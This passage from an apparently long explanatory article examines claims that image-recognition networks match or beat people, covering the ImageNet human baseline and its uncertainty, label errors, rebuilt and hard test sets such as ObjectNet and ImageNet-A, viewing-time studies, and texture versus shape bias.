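According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won, and to 6.7% in 2014, when Google's GoogLeNet won.

### The network behind the claim

He and colleagues, at Microsoft, made two changes to the networks of the time. Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum *y* of its inputs and passes it through a simple function. The usual function, the rectifier, leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The team's version lets some of the negative sum through:

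*f*(*y*) = *y* if *y* > 0, and *a* × *y* otherwise.

The network learns the factor *a* along with its other parameters. Learning *a* cut the top-5 error of a 14-layer test network from 13.34% to 12.75%.

The second change was to the random weights that a network starts with. If they are too large or too small, the signal grows or shrinks at every layer, and a deep network can't learn. For the usual rectifier, the team calculated that the weights of a unit with *n* inputs should have a standard deviation of √(2/*n*), which keeps the signal about equally strong across layers. A 30-layer network learned with these starting weights but made no progress with those from an earlier method.

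The error rate of 4.94% came from combining six networks. The best single network had an error rate of 5.71%, which is worse than the human figure. Combining networks is normal in competitions, but it means the paper compared six networks with one person.

### The person behind the 5.1%

Russakovsky and colleagues had measured human performance to compare it with GoogLeNet's. They built a web page that showed one test picture next to the list of 1,000 labels, with 13 example pictures for each label. The annotator could scroll or search through the list and had to pick five labels. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they overlooked labels they didn't know were on the list, so the team relied on two annotators who had practised.

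The first annotator practised on 500 pictures, then labelled 1,500 test pictures at an average of about one a minute. Many took only a moment, but pictures of dogs, birds or monkeys could take several minutes of concentration. The annotator got 76 pictures wrong, which gives the 5.1%. On the same 1,500 pictures, GoogLeNet got 102 wrong, or 6.8%, so the human did better in the first published result of this comparison. The difference was statistically significant at the 95% level.

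The second annotator practised on 100 pictures and then labelled 258, with an error rate of 12.0%, about twice GoogLeNet's 5.8% on the same pictures. Nearly half of the annotator's errors happened because the annotator had not considered the correct label. Kaiming He and colleagues used only the first annotator's result as the human level.

### A gap of two pictures

The first annotator saw a random sample of 1,500 pictures, and another sample would have given a slightly different error. The standard 95% interval for an error rate *p* measured on *n* pictures is

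*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.051 and *n* = 1,500, the interval for the human error rate is 5.1% plus or minus 1.1 percentage points, or about 4.0% to 6.2%. The network's interval is much narrower, about 0.13 points either way, because the server scored the network on all 100,000 test pictures.

The gap between 5.1% and 4.94% is 0.16 points, about a seventh of the margin of error in the human figure and equal to about two pictures in a sample of 1,500. If the annotator had got two more right, the human error would have been 4.93%, just below the network's. The organisers had found five wrong labels in a check of the same size, so labelling errors could have decided the result. Reducing the human margin of error to plus or minus 0.16 points would have required the annotator to label about 72,000 pictures, which would take 1,200 hours at one a minute.

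The interval also leaves out the differences between people, which were far larger than the gap. The two annotators' error rates were almost seven points apart. They also tended to make different mistakes. Both were wrong on only 2.4% of the 204 pictures they both labelled, while GoogLeNet was wrong on 4.9%. This comparison isn't fair either, since the two people had ten guesses per picture between them. But it suggests that a committee of people would have done better than the single annotator, just as the six networks together did better than one.

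By the end of 2015, the same Microsoft team had reached an error of 3.57% with a new design called ResNet. This is below the lower end of the human interval, so a network can reasonably be said to have beaten that annotator at that task by then. *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits ResNet as the first to do so and still gives about 5% as the error of a trained human.

### Different mistakes

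Russakovsky and colleagues went through the errors of the first annotator and GoogLeNet by hand and sorted most of them by cause.

| Cause | Annotator (76 errors) | GoogLeNet (102 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar species or breeds | 28 | 7 |
| Annotator unaware that the label existed | 18 | does not apply |
| Too few example pictures for the label | 4 | does not apply |
| Several listed objects in one picture | 12 | 24 |
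| Very small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photo filter that changed colours or contrast | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other abstract form | 0 | 6 |

About two thirds of the annotator's errors are in the first three rows, and these depend at least as much on knowing the list of labels as on seeing. The annotator had practised on one picture for every two labels, while the networks had trained on about 1,280 pictures per label. In many of its errors, GoogLeNet failed to detect what was there, such as an ant on a flower stem or the sunglasses on a standing person. The annotator never missed an object because it was small or thin. People can use the rest of the scene to identify an object, for instance to work out that a few feathers near someone's hand belong to a quill.

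The Microsoft system had similar weaknesses, although its average was better. It made no errors on 113 of the 1,000 labels, but misclassified 49% of letter openers, 38% of spotlights and 36% of restaurants. Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that the result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general. They noted that machines still made obvious errors on everyday categories in cases that are trivial for people. Russakovsky and colleagues, however, expected that people would soon need significant effort, expertise and time to beat the best systems on this benchmark.

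The first row of the table shows a real strength of the networks. Most people can recognise a dog in a picture, but few could name the 120 breeds on the list, along with its snakes, monkeys and birds. GoogLeNet did this better than an annotator who had practised and could consult example pictures. Nobody in these studies tested a team of dog judges and ornithologists, who might have done much better, but no single expert knows all of these groups.

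### The rebuilt test set

The human figure was uncertain by about a percentage point, but the choice of pictures can change a network's score by much more. Recht and colleagues made three versions of their rebuilt ImageNet test set, each with 10,000 pictures from the same pool of Flickr photographs, and checked the labels by hand. The versions differ in how many online workers had selected the pictures as matching their labels.

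| How the team chose the new pictures | Average share of workers who ticked them | Change in accuracy with one guess | Change in accuracy with five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| To match the original pictures' shares | 73% | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
| At least 70% of workers ticked the picture | 85% | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
| The ten most-ticked pictures for each label | 93% | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

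All three sets consist of correctly labelled Flickr photographs, but the average top-5 score differs by 10 points between the first and the last, about 60 times the gap between the Microsoft system and the annotator.

The networks scored slightly above their old scores on the most-ticked pictures, probably because a worker who scans a grid of 48 pictures ticks the ones that are easy to recognise. A picture that almost everyone ticks is likely to be a clear and typical example, and the networks had learned from many such examples. Recht and colleagues suggest that small objects, photo filters and unusual poses may have made the other pictures harder, but they did not establish the cause. Engstrom and colleagues showed that part of the drop in the first row also came from noise in the workers' votes.

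Tuning to the old test pictures does not explain why the networks did worse on the new ones. It should have made the newest networks lose the most, since their designers had had the most chances to tune them, but each extra point of accuracy on the old pictures came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why all the networks fell together. Suppose every picture has a difficulty and every network a skill *s*, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the network's accuracy is

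Φ((*s* − *μ*)/√(*σ*² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A harder test set has a higher *μ*, which lowers the number inside Φ by the same amount for every network. On the original pictures, AlexNet was right 56.5% of the time and the best network 82.9%. Lowering the number by 0.34 for both predicts about 43% and 73% on the new pictures, and the real results were 44.0% and 72.2%. The model is only an illustration, but it fits the networks well. If people also fitted it, their accuracy should fall on the new pictures too.

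### Five trained people

Shankar and colleagues tested this in a year-long experiment. They first replaced the single official labels. Three of them reviewed every answer that 72 networks had given on 40,683 pictures from the original and rebuilt sets, and marked it right or wrong. They found that 18.2% of the original pictures had more than one correct label. Each system now had one guess per picture, which counted as correct if the reviewers accepted it. This measure, multi-label accuracy, is stricter than top-5 scoring and more lenient than comparing one guess with one official label.

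Five people then trained for about two months on other ImageNet pictures. They practised on difficult groups such as terriers and monkeys, wrote a guide to 431 of the labels, and got help with the dogs from someone who had judged dog shows for 20 years. Over 28 days, each labelled 1,000 original and 1,000 rebuilt pictures in random order, with 100 example pictures available for each label. They took a median of 26 seconds per picture.

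The table gives multi-label accuracy in percent, first for the original pictures and then for the rebuilt ones. The best network was trained on a billion Instagram pictures as well as ImageNet. ResNet-50 is a single network of the type that won in 2015.

| | All labels | Without dogs | Objects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 / 75.7 | 84.9 / 76.8 | 82.5 / 72.8 |
| Best network | 95.5 / 89.6 | 96.0 / 90.1 | 95.0 / 89.1 |
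| Person A | 91.9 / 91.1 | 94.2 / 93.4 | 97.0 / 96.7 |
| Person B | 94.7 / 93.9 | 96.9 / 96.0 | 98.3 / 97.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 / 96.7 | 98.4 / 98.6 | 99.1 / 99.8 |
| Person D | 95.7 / 94.8 | 97.3 / 96.6 | 98.8 / 98.4 |
| Person E | 97.3 / 96.5 | 98.7 / 97.3 | 98.8 / 97.0 |

On the original pictures with all the labels, the best network of 2020 scored about the same as the five people. Three of the people scored slightly higher than the network, and two scored lower. Shankar and colleagues estimate that all five were 3 to 9 percentage points better than the networks of early 2015, when He and colleagues made their claim.

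People's scores on the rebuilt pictures stayed within a point of their original scores, while the best network fell about six points, from 95.5% to 89.6%. Under the difficulty model, person C should then have fallen from 96.2% to about 91%, but this person scored 96.7%. The new pictures were harder for networks but not for people, so a single scale of difficulty can't describe both.

Dog pictures account for much of the people's remaining error. The sample had about one picture per label, so the figures imply that the five people got roughly 14% to 25% of the original dog pictures wrong, compared with about 8% for the best network. On the 590 labels for inanimate objects, every person did better than every network. There were ten pictures that all five people got wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. There were 27 that all 72 networks got wrong, and 19 of those showed objects such as a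 cup or a nail. Only two pictures, both of dogs, were in both groups.

The experiment has a weakness that favours the people. All five helped write the paper, and three of them had also helped write the answer key. Those three waited six months before training, to forget the pictures. The other two, D and E, had not seen the test pictures before, and both beat the best network. In the final check, the reviewers saw people's and networks' answers mixed together and could not look up their own. But all five people had agreed on how to tell similar labels apart, and the networks did not have their guide.

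### Errors in the answer key

Several teams have re-examined ImageNet's labels since 2020, usually to find pictures with more than one right answer or none. Tsipras and colleagues had workers choose among several candidate labels for 10,000 validation pictures instead of confirming a single one. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer and colleagues, 2020) collected new labels for the validation set and treated the original labels as another system's answers. Recent networks agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did. Once networks pass that point, the original labels are a poor guide to which of two networks is better.

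*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough revision so far. Seven annotators trained by the team worked through the 50,000 validation pictures in groups of related labels. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, that a third of the pictures showed objects from several categories, and that 3.8% showed no object from ImageNet's categories. The team traced one picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah and found that it showed a sidewinder, an American snake that looks nearly identical.

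This is far more than the 0.3% the organisers estimated in 2014. The two checks covered different pictures, but the organisers gathered both sets in the same way. The larger figure probably reflects stricter checking of species and new definitions for badly named labels.

If 12% of the labels are wrong, an observer who always named the right object could match the official label at most 88% of the time. Yet the best networks reach about 91%, because the training pictures went through the same labelling process and a network can learn the typical mistakes of that process along with the objects. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compares old and new labels for 625 of the 1,000 categories, and its results fit this explanation. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet, scored about 90% with either set, but on almost 6% of the pictures its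 answer matched the old label and none of the new ones. For OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o, the figure was under 4%.

An ordinary person doesn't know these labelling habits and loses points for correct answers that differ from the official labels. A network's small lead over a person may therefore come partly from reproducing errors in those labels.

### The mistakes that top networks still make

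Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, asked how many of a top network's apparent errors were real. They collected all 676 pictures that a large Google network had got wrong according to the corrected labels from Shankar and colleagues. A panel of five reviewed each picture, sometimes with the help of an image search. The network had labeled one picture of a plain yellow car "taxi". The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis, and decided that the network was right.

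Of the 676 answers counted as errors, 298 (44%) were not clear errors, because the network's answer was correct or debatable, or the original label was faulty. About 41% of the remaining 378 were major mistakes, obviously wrong to anyone who knew the labels. In one, the network labelled pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. About 14% of the 378 looked like shortcuts, such as answering "desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and mouse but no computer in view.

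The panel also compared two networks with person E on the 1,000 original pictures from 2020, using its updated labels.

| | All labels | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google network (ViT-3B) | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Second network (Greedy Soups) | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Person E | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

This is much better evidence for the machines than the 2015 result, because both networks come out ahead overall even with carefully reviewed labels and against the best of five well-trained people. Their lead comes from the pictures of organisms. On objects, person E and the better network differ by about one picture in 590, so they are effectively level.

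The comparison slightly favours the networks, because the panel looked for overlooked correct answers only in pictures the networks had got wrong. Vasudevan and colleagues also compared the new networks with people only on the original pictures, although Shankar and colleagues had found the widest gap between people and networks on the rebuilt ones.

They also collected a probing set of 68 pictures on which at least three of four top networks had made a major mistake. One of the four, a version of the CoCa network that had not trained on ImageNet's labels, got 24 of the 68 right. A version with ImageNet training, which the panel had not used to select the pictures, got 42 right. The panel judged that a person who knew the labels would find these pictures easy, but did not test anyone on them.

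### ImageNet accuracy in 2026

The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017, when the winning top-5 error was 2.25%. Researchers have since mostly reported accuracy with a single guess. The version of CoCa trained on ImageNet reached 91.0% in 2022. Volkov and colleagues note that single-guess accuracy is still the most commonly reported figure in visual recognition, and that most researchers compute it with the labels from 2012. With their new labels, networks trained on ImageNet score at most 1.2 points higher, and multimodal models score 5 to 6 points higher. Part of any rise comes from more lenient scoring, since a picture with several correct labels is easier to get right.

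Multimodal models can recognise ImageNet's categories without special training, but those Kisel and colleagues tested were less accurate than specialised networks. On the 625 categories, GPT-4o scored 76.4% with the old labels and 82.4% with the new ones. The open model Qwen3-VL's score rose from 68.7% to 76.7%.

These scores also depend on how the tester asks the question. The open model LLaVA-OneVision scored 43.4% with the old labels when it had to choose from the full list of 1,000 names and any answer outside the list counted as wrong. It scored 62.0% when it could answer freely and a program matched its answer to the closest name. Kisel and colleagues tested an August 2024 version of GPT-4o and left out GPT-5 because they had technical problems accessing it, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

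## Photographs collected to be hard: ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and viewing time

ImageNet's test pictures mostly show objects clearly and from familiar angles, so researchers can't tell from a high score how a network will do on less typical photographs. They have tried three ways of getting harder real photographs. For ObjectNet, people photographed household objects in randomly assigned rooms and positions. For ImageNet-A, researchers kept only photographs that a network got wrong. In a study of viewing time, researchers measured how long people needed to see each picture to recognise the object. Networks trained only on ImageNet did far worse than people on all three kinds of hard picture. Later models closed much of the gap, but only the viewing-time study tested people and machines on the same pictures under carefully recorded conditions.

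### ObjectNet: household objects in random positions

If the teapots in a network's training pictures usually stand upright in kitchens, the network can use the kitchen as a shortcut to identify them. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tried to remove such shortcuts in *ObjectNet* by assigning each object's orientation and room at random, as in a controlled experiment. When a teapot is as likely to lie on its side in a bedroom as to stand in a kitchen, the room no longer helps to identify it.

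Workers on Mechanical Turk took the ObjectNet pictures at home with their phones. Each worker chose an object they owned from a list of ten kinds. The program then assigned one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. An animation showed a box with labelled faces turning into the required position, and the worker lined up the object with this box on the phone's screen. The team described most objects only in words, because example pictures might have led workers to choose typical ones.

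Nearly 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 pictures, and the team kept 50,000, which show 313 kinds of object. About 23% of the submitted pictures were photographs of a screen, from workers who did not have the object. Reviewers kept pictures that were hard to recognise unless they clearly broke the rules, to avoid favouring pictures that are easy for people. The team did not try to make the pictures hard in every way, so most objects are near the centre and barely obscured. The collection also covers only indoor objects that people can move safely, and some kinds of object still tend to have particular colours.

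Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to the best of 2018, on ObjectNet photographs of the 113 kinds of object that the two collections share. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object, whether the networks were allowed one guess or five. Newer networks did better on both collections, but the gap stayed about the same size.

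Training on ObjectNet's own pictures helped less than usual. ResNet-152, a large network from the family that won the ImageNet contest in 2015, got 29% right with one guess. It got 39% after the team retrained its last layer on eight ObjectNet pictures per object, and only 50% with 64 per object. On 11 other collections, eight pictures per category had typically added about 37 points. The team forbids anyone else to train on ObjectNet, and marked every picture with a thin red border so that researchers can recognise copies in a training set.

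Barbu and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the random rooms, rotations and camera angles, but their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. For each kind of object, they ranked the four rooms by ResNet-152's accuracy, then compared the average accuracy in the best rooms with the average in the worst. The gap was 15 points. The same method gave 20 points for rotations and 15 for camera angles. But with only about 40 pictures of an object per room, some rooms will score higher by chance, and ranking the rooms first includes these chance differences in the gap. Even if the rooms had no effect, chance would produce a gap of more than ten points.

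The human baseline was informal. Seven annotators were asked which objects were present in a scene and got about 95% right, a figure that Barbu and colleagues call preliminary. The networks had the different and sometimes harder task of naming the one object the photographer had been told to show.

### How much of the drop came from clutter and labels

Networks trained on ImageNet have learned mostly from pictures with one main object, while a photograph taken in someone's living room usually shows several. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, argued that the ObjectNet team had mixed up finding an object in a scene with recognising it. He drew a box around the target object in all 18,574 pictures from the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, and gave the networks only what was inside the box.

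The networks' accuracy on the boxed objects was 10 to 15 points higher than the published results for whole pictures, and 20 to 30 points higher than Borji's own. His whole-picture results were worse than the published ones, possibly because the two teams prepared the pictures differently. For bananas, average accuracy rose from 27% to 70%. Borji nevertheless concluded that ObjectNet remained hard for networks, since adding 25 points to the best published score would not have closed the gap. A box drawn by a person also shows the network where the object is, whereas people looking at a whole photograph have to find it themselves.

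Labels are another possible cause of the drop. Each ObjectNet picture has one official label, and a network that correctly names another object in the picture gets no credit. Allowing five guesses only partly solves this, since all five may name other objects in view. Other researchers had begun to accept several correct answers per picture for ImageNet, but Borji could not do this for ObjectNet because no one had listed every object in its pictures.

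Mayo and colleagues later tested networks under conditions that removed most of the clutter and confusing labels. They cropped ImageNet and ObjectNet pictures in the same way, used only 50 household objects that are easy to tell apart, and chose ObjectNet pictures in which the cropped object was clear. They also gave most of the networks extra training on ImageNet pictures of those objects. ResNet-152 still got 90.3% of the ImageNet pictures right but only 64.5% of the ObjectNet pictures, a gap of about 26 points that clutter and labels could hardly explain.

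The gap was much smaller for CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained to match pictures from the web with their captions. A CLIP model can label a picture without special training by choosing the label whose text fits the picture best. The CLIP model that did best on ObjectNet correctly labeled 92.0% of the ImageNet pictures and 86.9% of the ObjectNet pictures.

### ImageNet-A: photographs that a network got wrong

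Recht and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty the same when they rebuilt the ImageNet test set. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) instead used models to select images for a deliberately harder test set, in five steps.

1. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories so that any confusion between them would be a glaring mistake. Taking a Persian cat for a candle is such a mistake, while taking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier is not.
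2. They downloaded photographs with matching tags from the photo site Flickr, the wildlife site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo.
3. They showed ten crops of each photograph to two versions of the network ResNet-50. They deleted the photograph if either version labelled any crop correctly or gave the correct label a probability above 15%.
4. They kept at most 15 photographs of any one confusion, so that a few common errors would not dominate the set.
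5. Graduate students who had memorised the categories picked out clear photographs that showed only one of them.

For dragonflies, the team started with 81,413 photographs. The filter in step 3 left 8,925, or about 11%, that both versions of ResNet-50 had failed on, although some of these were unclear or wrongly tagged. Step 4 left 1,452, and the students picked 80. The finished collection has 7,500 unaltered photographs.

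Typical networks get at least 90% right on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the 200 categories in ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-A itself, a newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17% right and AlexNet 1.77%. DeiT-base, a more recent network with a very different design, reached 28.2%, the best result in the paper. A ResNet-50 first trained on about ten times as many pictures reached 11.4%. Training a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A did not improve its accuracy on the remaining 20%.

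Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate pictures and noticed several apparent shortcuts. Networks associated snow with shovels, wood with nails, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. For pictures of a swimming alligator, their predictions jumped between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel. These observations are informal, but they fit the evidence that networks use backgrounds to identify objects.

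The team estimated that its graduate students got about 90% of ImageNet-A right. This is a weak human baseline, because students had also built the collection and kept only pictures that were clear to them. Selection therefore affected both the human and the model results, since the collection excluded pictures that ResNet-50 could recognise and many that people could not.

### Why selection can make equal models look unequal

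Suppose models A and B each label 90% of 1,000 images correctly, and their errors are independent. If a tester keeps only the 100 images that A gets wrong, A scores 0% on them and B still scores 90%. If the tester had filtered with B instead, the scores would be reversed.

Real models often fail on the same images. If B misses a share *q* of the images that A misses, B's score on the selected set is 1 − *q*. B gets 900 of the original 1,000 images right in every row of this table.

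| Of A's 100 errors, B also misses | A's score on the selected images | B's score on the selected images |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (independent errors) | 0% | 90% |
| 50 | 0% | 50% |
| 90 | 0% | 10% |
| 100 (identical errors) | 0% | 0% |

B's score on the selected images therefore depends on both its overall accuracy and how similar its errors are to A's. The first results on ImageNet-A suggest that the early networks had very similar weaknesses, since AlexNet also failed on about 98% of the pictures despite differing in design from ResNet-50. Their ordinary errors probably overlap less, because the filter kept only pictures on which ResNet-50 was far from the right answer.

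The same reasoning applies if B is a person. Someone whose errors overlap little with ResNet-50's would score high on ImageNet-A even if the two were equally accurate on unselected pictures. The estimated 90% for people and 2% for ResNet-50 therefore can't show how much better people are in general. They do show that people could label thousands of clear, unaltered photographs that the leading networks of the time could not, which refutes the claim that those networks could recognise whatever a person can.

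The main defence of photographs collected to be hard is that they are for finding failures, which doesn't require a fair ranking. Hendrycks and colleagues used ImageNet-A to check methods meant to make networks more robust. One method replaces the textures in training pictures with those of paintings, so that a network has to rely more on shape. It had greatly improved results on artificially corrupted pictures but added only 0.13 points on ImageNet-A, a weakness that tests on the corrupted pictures alone would not have revealed.

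The defence is weaker when researchers use the collection to compare designs, as Hendrycks and colleagues also did. A new network may score higher because it recognises more, or partly because it makes different mistakes from ResNet-50. Phang and colleagues found that their rankings of language models changed with the choice of filter. They do not reject using models to select test items, but advise caution when comparing models on the resulting tests. This caution also applies to newer tests such as HumanSightBench, whose items were also screened with models.

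### Minimum viewing time: difficulty measured on people

Mayo and colleagues wanted to measure difficulty without relying on any model, since models change quickly. They took 4,771 of the cropped pictures of 50 household objects, about half from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet. A viewer looked at a cross for half a second. The picture then appeared for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds, followed by a scrambled version of it to interrupt further processing. The viewer then picked one of 50 names, with no time limit.

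For each picture, the team collected answers from seven viewers at each of the six durations. 2,647 online workers completed 200,382 trials. The minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which most viewers recognised the object. At durations up to 250 milliseconds, people don't have time to move their eyes, so they have only a single glance in which to recognise the object.

The team also counted how many of the 42 answers for each picture were wrong. Most pictures had few wrong answers, and only a small number were hard at nearly every duration. The distributions for ImageNet and ObjectNet were almost the same. A preliminary test with 340 pictures from COCO showed a similar or even stronger skew toward easy pictures. Random rooms and rotations had lowered the networks' accuracy by dozens of points but made little difference to people, so ObjectNet's extra difficulty is mostly for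 machines.

The table shows the percent accuracy of several models on pictures with three of the six minimum viewing times. The first figure in each cell is for ImageNet and the second is for ObjectNet. One of the two ResNet-50 networks was also trained on a much larger collection of web pictures.

| Model | 17 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.4 / 76.1 | 81.1 / 49.1 | 49.0 / 20.6 |
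| ResNet-50 | 94.4 / 80.3 | 85.2 / 62.9 | 64.7 / 27.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 93.8 / 85.5 | 93.7 / 68.7 | 72.7 / 30.7 |
| ResNet-50 with web pictures | 96.2 / 94.0 | 96.7 / 83.8 | 77.9 / 47.2 |
| Small CLIP model (ViT-B/32) | 95.6 / 88.9 | 79.3 / 61.2 | 48.6 / 33.6 |
| Large CLIP model (ViT-L/14, higher resolution) | 98.1 / 96.6 | 91.5 / 91.1 | 73.9 / 70.1 |

All the models did much worse on pictures that people needed ten seconds to recognise than on pictures that people recognised almost at once. No model was used to define these difficulty levels, so the agreement between people and machines is not trivial.

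Mayo and colleagues write that most model families hardly improve on hard pictures as they grow, which is true of the accuracy gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet but not of accuracy itself. ResNet-152 did better than ResNet-18 on the hardest pictures from both collections, but it gained more on ImageNet, so the gap grew from 28 to 42 points. On the easiest pictures, the gap shrank from 18 to 8 points. Someone who looked only at easy pictures would conclude that larger networks were closing the gap.

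More varied training pictures improved accuracy more than extra layers did. Training on web pictures raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the hardest ObjectNet pictures from 27.0% to 47.2%, while the much deeper ResNet-152, trained without those pictures, reached only 30.7%.

CLIP was the only family whose gap shrank clearly on hard pictures as the models grew, from 15 points for the small model to about 4 for the large one. Mayo and colleagues could not explain this. Part of the reason may be that the other models, unlike CLIP, got extra training on ImageNet pictures, which probably raised their ImageNet scores more than their ObjectNet scores. Which model looks best also depends on the collection. On the hardest ImageNet pictures, ResNet-50 trained with web pictures beat the large CLIP model by 4 points, but on the hardest ObjectNet pictures, CLIP won by 23.

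### How the models compared with people

Over all the cropped pictures, the large CLIP model scored 92.0% and 86.9%, close to the roughly 90% that online workers reached with ten seconds per picture. The twelve people tested in a laboratory got nearly everything right with ten seconds and did hardly any worse on the hardest pictures, where the large CLIP model scored between 70% and 74%. At 17 milliseconds, the laboratory group did only about half as well as the online workers, probably because many of the online workers' screens showed the picture for longer than that.

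The difficulty levels favour people somewhat, because a picture has a minimum viewing time only if most viewers recognised it at one of the durations. Pictures that most people can't recognise even in ten seconds drop out, including any that a model would label correctly. ImageNet-A's filter instead removed pictures that ResNet-50 labelled correctly.

The cropping probably helps the machines, because it removes clutter and the need to search for the object. The objects were all familiar household items, so the study does not test the networks' strength in telling breeds and species apart. In MIT's news article *Image recognition accuracy* (2023), Simon Kornblith of the AI company Anthropic, who was not involved in the study, said the best systems were "only a bit worse than humans" on pictures that people can recognise given enough time.

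It is still unclear what makes a picture hard for people. Hard pictures tend to look less typical, with worse lighting or partly hidden objects, but 16 attributes annotated for ImageNet, such as pose and background, showed no clear relation to viewing time. Three measurements from a ResNet-50 did show a clear relation. The network learned to label hard pictures later in training, reached its answer in later layers, and could be pushed from a correct answer to a wrong one by a smaller alteration. Mayo and colleagues used all three measurements to sort pictures into short, medium and long viewing times with 47.7% accuracy, which is better than chance.

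### ObjectNet and ImageNet-A scores since 2025

Researchers still use both collections to test new training methods. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) reports that a CLIP model gets 64.4% of ImageNet right, 54.7% of ObjectNet and 44.5% of ImageNet-A, with one guess per picture and no special training for any of them. Although this CLIP model is old and small, its ImageNet-A score is well above the original paper's best result of 28.2%. The correct label was among its first five guesses for 75.3% of the ImageNet-A pictures. The three collections cover different lists of objects, so the differences between these scores only roughly show the effect of harder pictures.

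The same paper shows that progress on ordinary pictures does not always carry over to harder ones. Further training the small CLIP model on captioned web pictures, with any of three methods, raised its accuracy on ImageNet by about 1 to 2 points but lowered it on ObjectNet by 3 to 4 points and hardly changed it on ImageNet-A. In 2019, by contrast, networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet.

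Larger models score much higher. *Perception Encoder* (2025), from Meta, reports that its best model averages 86.6% on tests of ImageNet robustness, again without special training. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) claims a record of 89.3% on ordinary ImageNet for models that learn ImageNet's labels only in a simple final layer. These figures come from different models and methods, but they suggest that unusual photographs of single objects are no longer the major obstacle they were in 2019. However, a model with a high average may still do poorly on one test, and the human figures of about 95% for ObjectNet and 90% for ImageNet-A are too rough to show whether a model scoring in this range matches people.

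## Silhouettes, distortions and adversarial images shown to people and machines

A photograph of a teapot lying on a bed differs from a typical one in its angle, background and lighting, so a network could fail on it for several reasons. Experimenters can narrow these down by changing one thing about a picture and showing the result to both people and models. Since 2018 several groups have done this with silhouettes, distorted photographs, objects with the wrong surface, and images computed to fool a network. They found that networks trained on ImageNet depend much more on local detail than people do. By 2021 the best models could match people who saw each picture briefly on most kinds of distortion, but the models and people still failed on different pictures. Results with adversarial images depend heavily on which images the researchers chose, and two groups have drawn very different conclusions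 from the same data.

### A cat with elephant skin

Many researchers at first believed that networks recognise objects by shape, as people do, according to the review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023). Geirhos and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). A CNN, or convolutional neural network, scans a picture with many small detectors, and was then the standard design for recognising images. The team's best-known pictures combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, using style transfer, a technique better known for repainting photographs in the manner of famous artists.

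1. Take a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin.
2. Run both through a network. For the cat, record where in the picture the detectors respond, which captures the layout. For the skin, record which detectors tend to respond together, wherever they do so, which captures the texture.
3. Adjust a third image until it has the layout of the cat and the texture of the skin.

One image has the outline, eyes and ears of a cat but is covered in grey wrinkles. People call it a cat, but a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet called it an Indian elephant.

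The team made 1,280 of these images, 80 for each of 16 categories. They used only objects and textures that all four tested networks had labelled correctly when shown separately. A network that answered "elephant" had therefore already recognised the cat in the original photograph.

Shape bias, the usual summary of the results, is the number of answers that name the shape divided by the number that name either the shape or the texture. People's shape bias was about 96%, and the networks' ranged from 17% to 43%. Shape bias measures preference rather than accuracy, because each picture contains evidence for both answers.

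Geirhos and colleagues also used simpler pictures in which shape and texture did not conflict. They converted 160 colour photographs of objects on a white background to greyscale, to black silhouettes and to drawings of the edges. A further 48 pictures showed only texture, typically a patch of an animal's coat that filled the frame. People and networks both did well on the colour and greyscale photographs and on the textures. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was wider on edge drawings.

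A network can learn to rely more on shape. The team repainted ImageNet's training pictures with the textures of randomly chosen paintings, so that an object's surface no longer helped to predict its label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training. Hendrycks and colleagues later found that this method barely helped on ImageNet-A, so a preference for shape does not by itself make a network good at unusual photographs.

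### Local shape and overall shape

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, found that networks respond to small pieces of an object's shape, so "texture" may not be the best word for what they use. When silhouettes were filled with the surfaces of other objects, shape played some role in how a network labelled man-made things but little or none in how it labelled animals. A later experiment disrupted the overall shape of objects while keeping local features such as short stretches of outline. People's accuracy fell to 28%, but the network gave the same labels as it had for the intact shapes. When the team instead altered the outline in small ways and kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty but the network failed.

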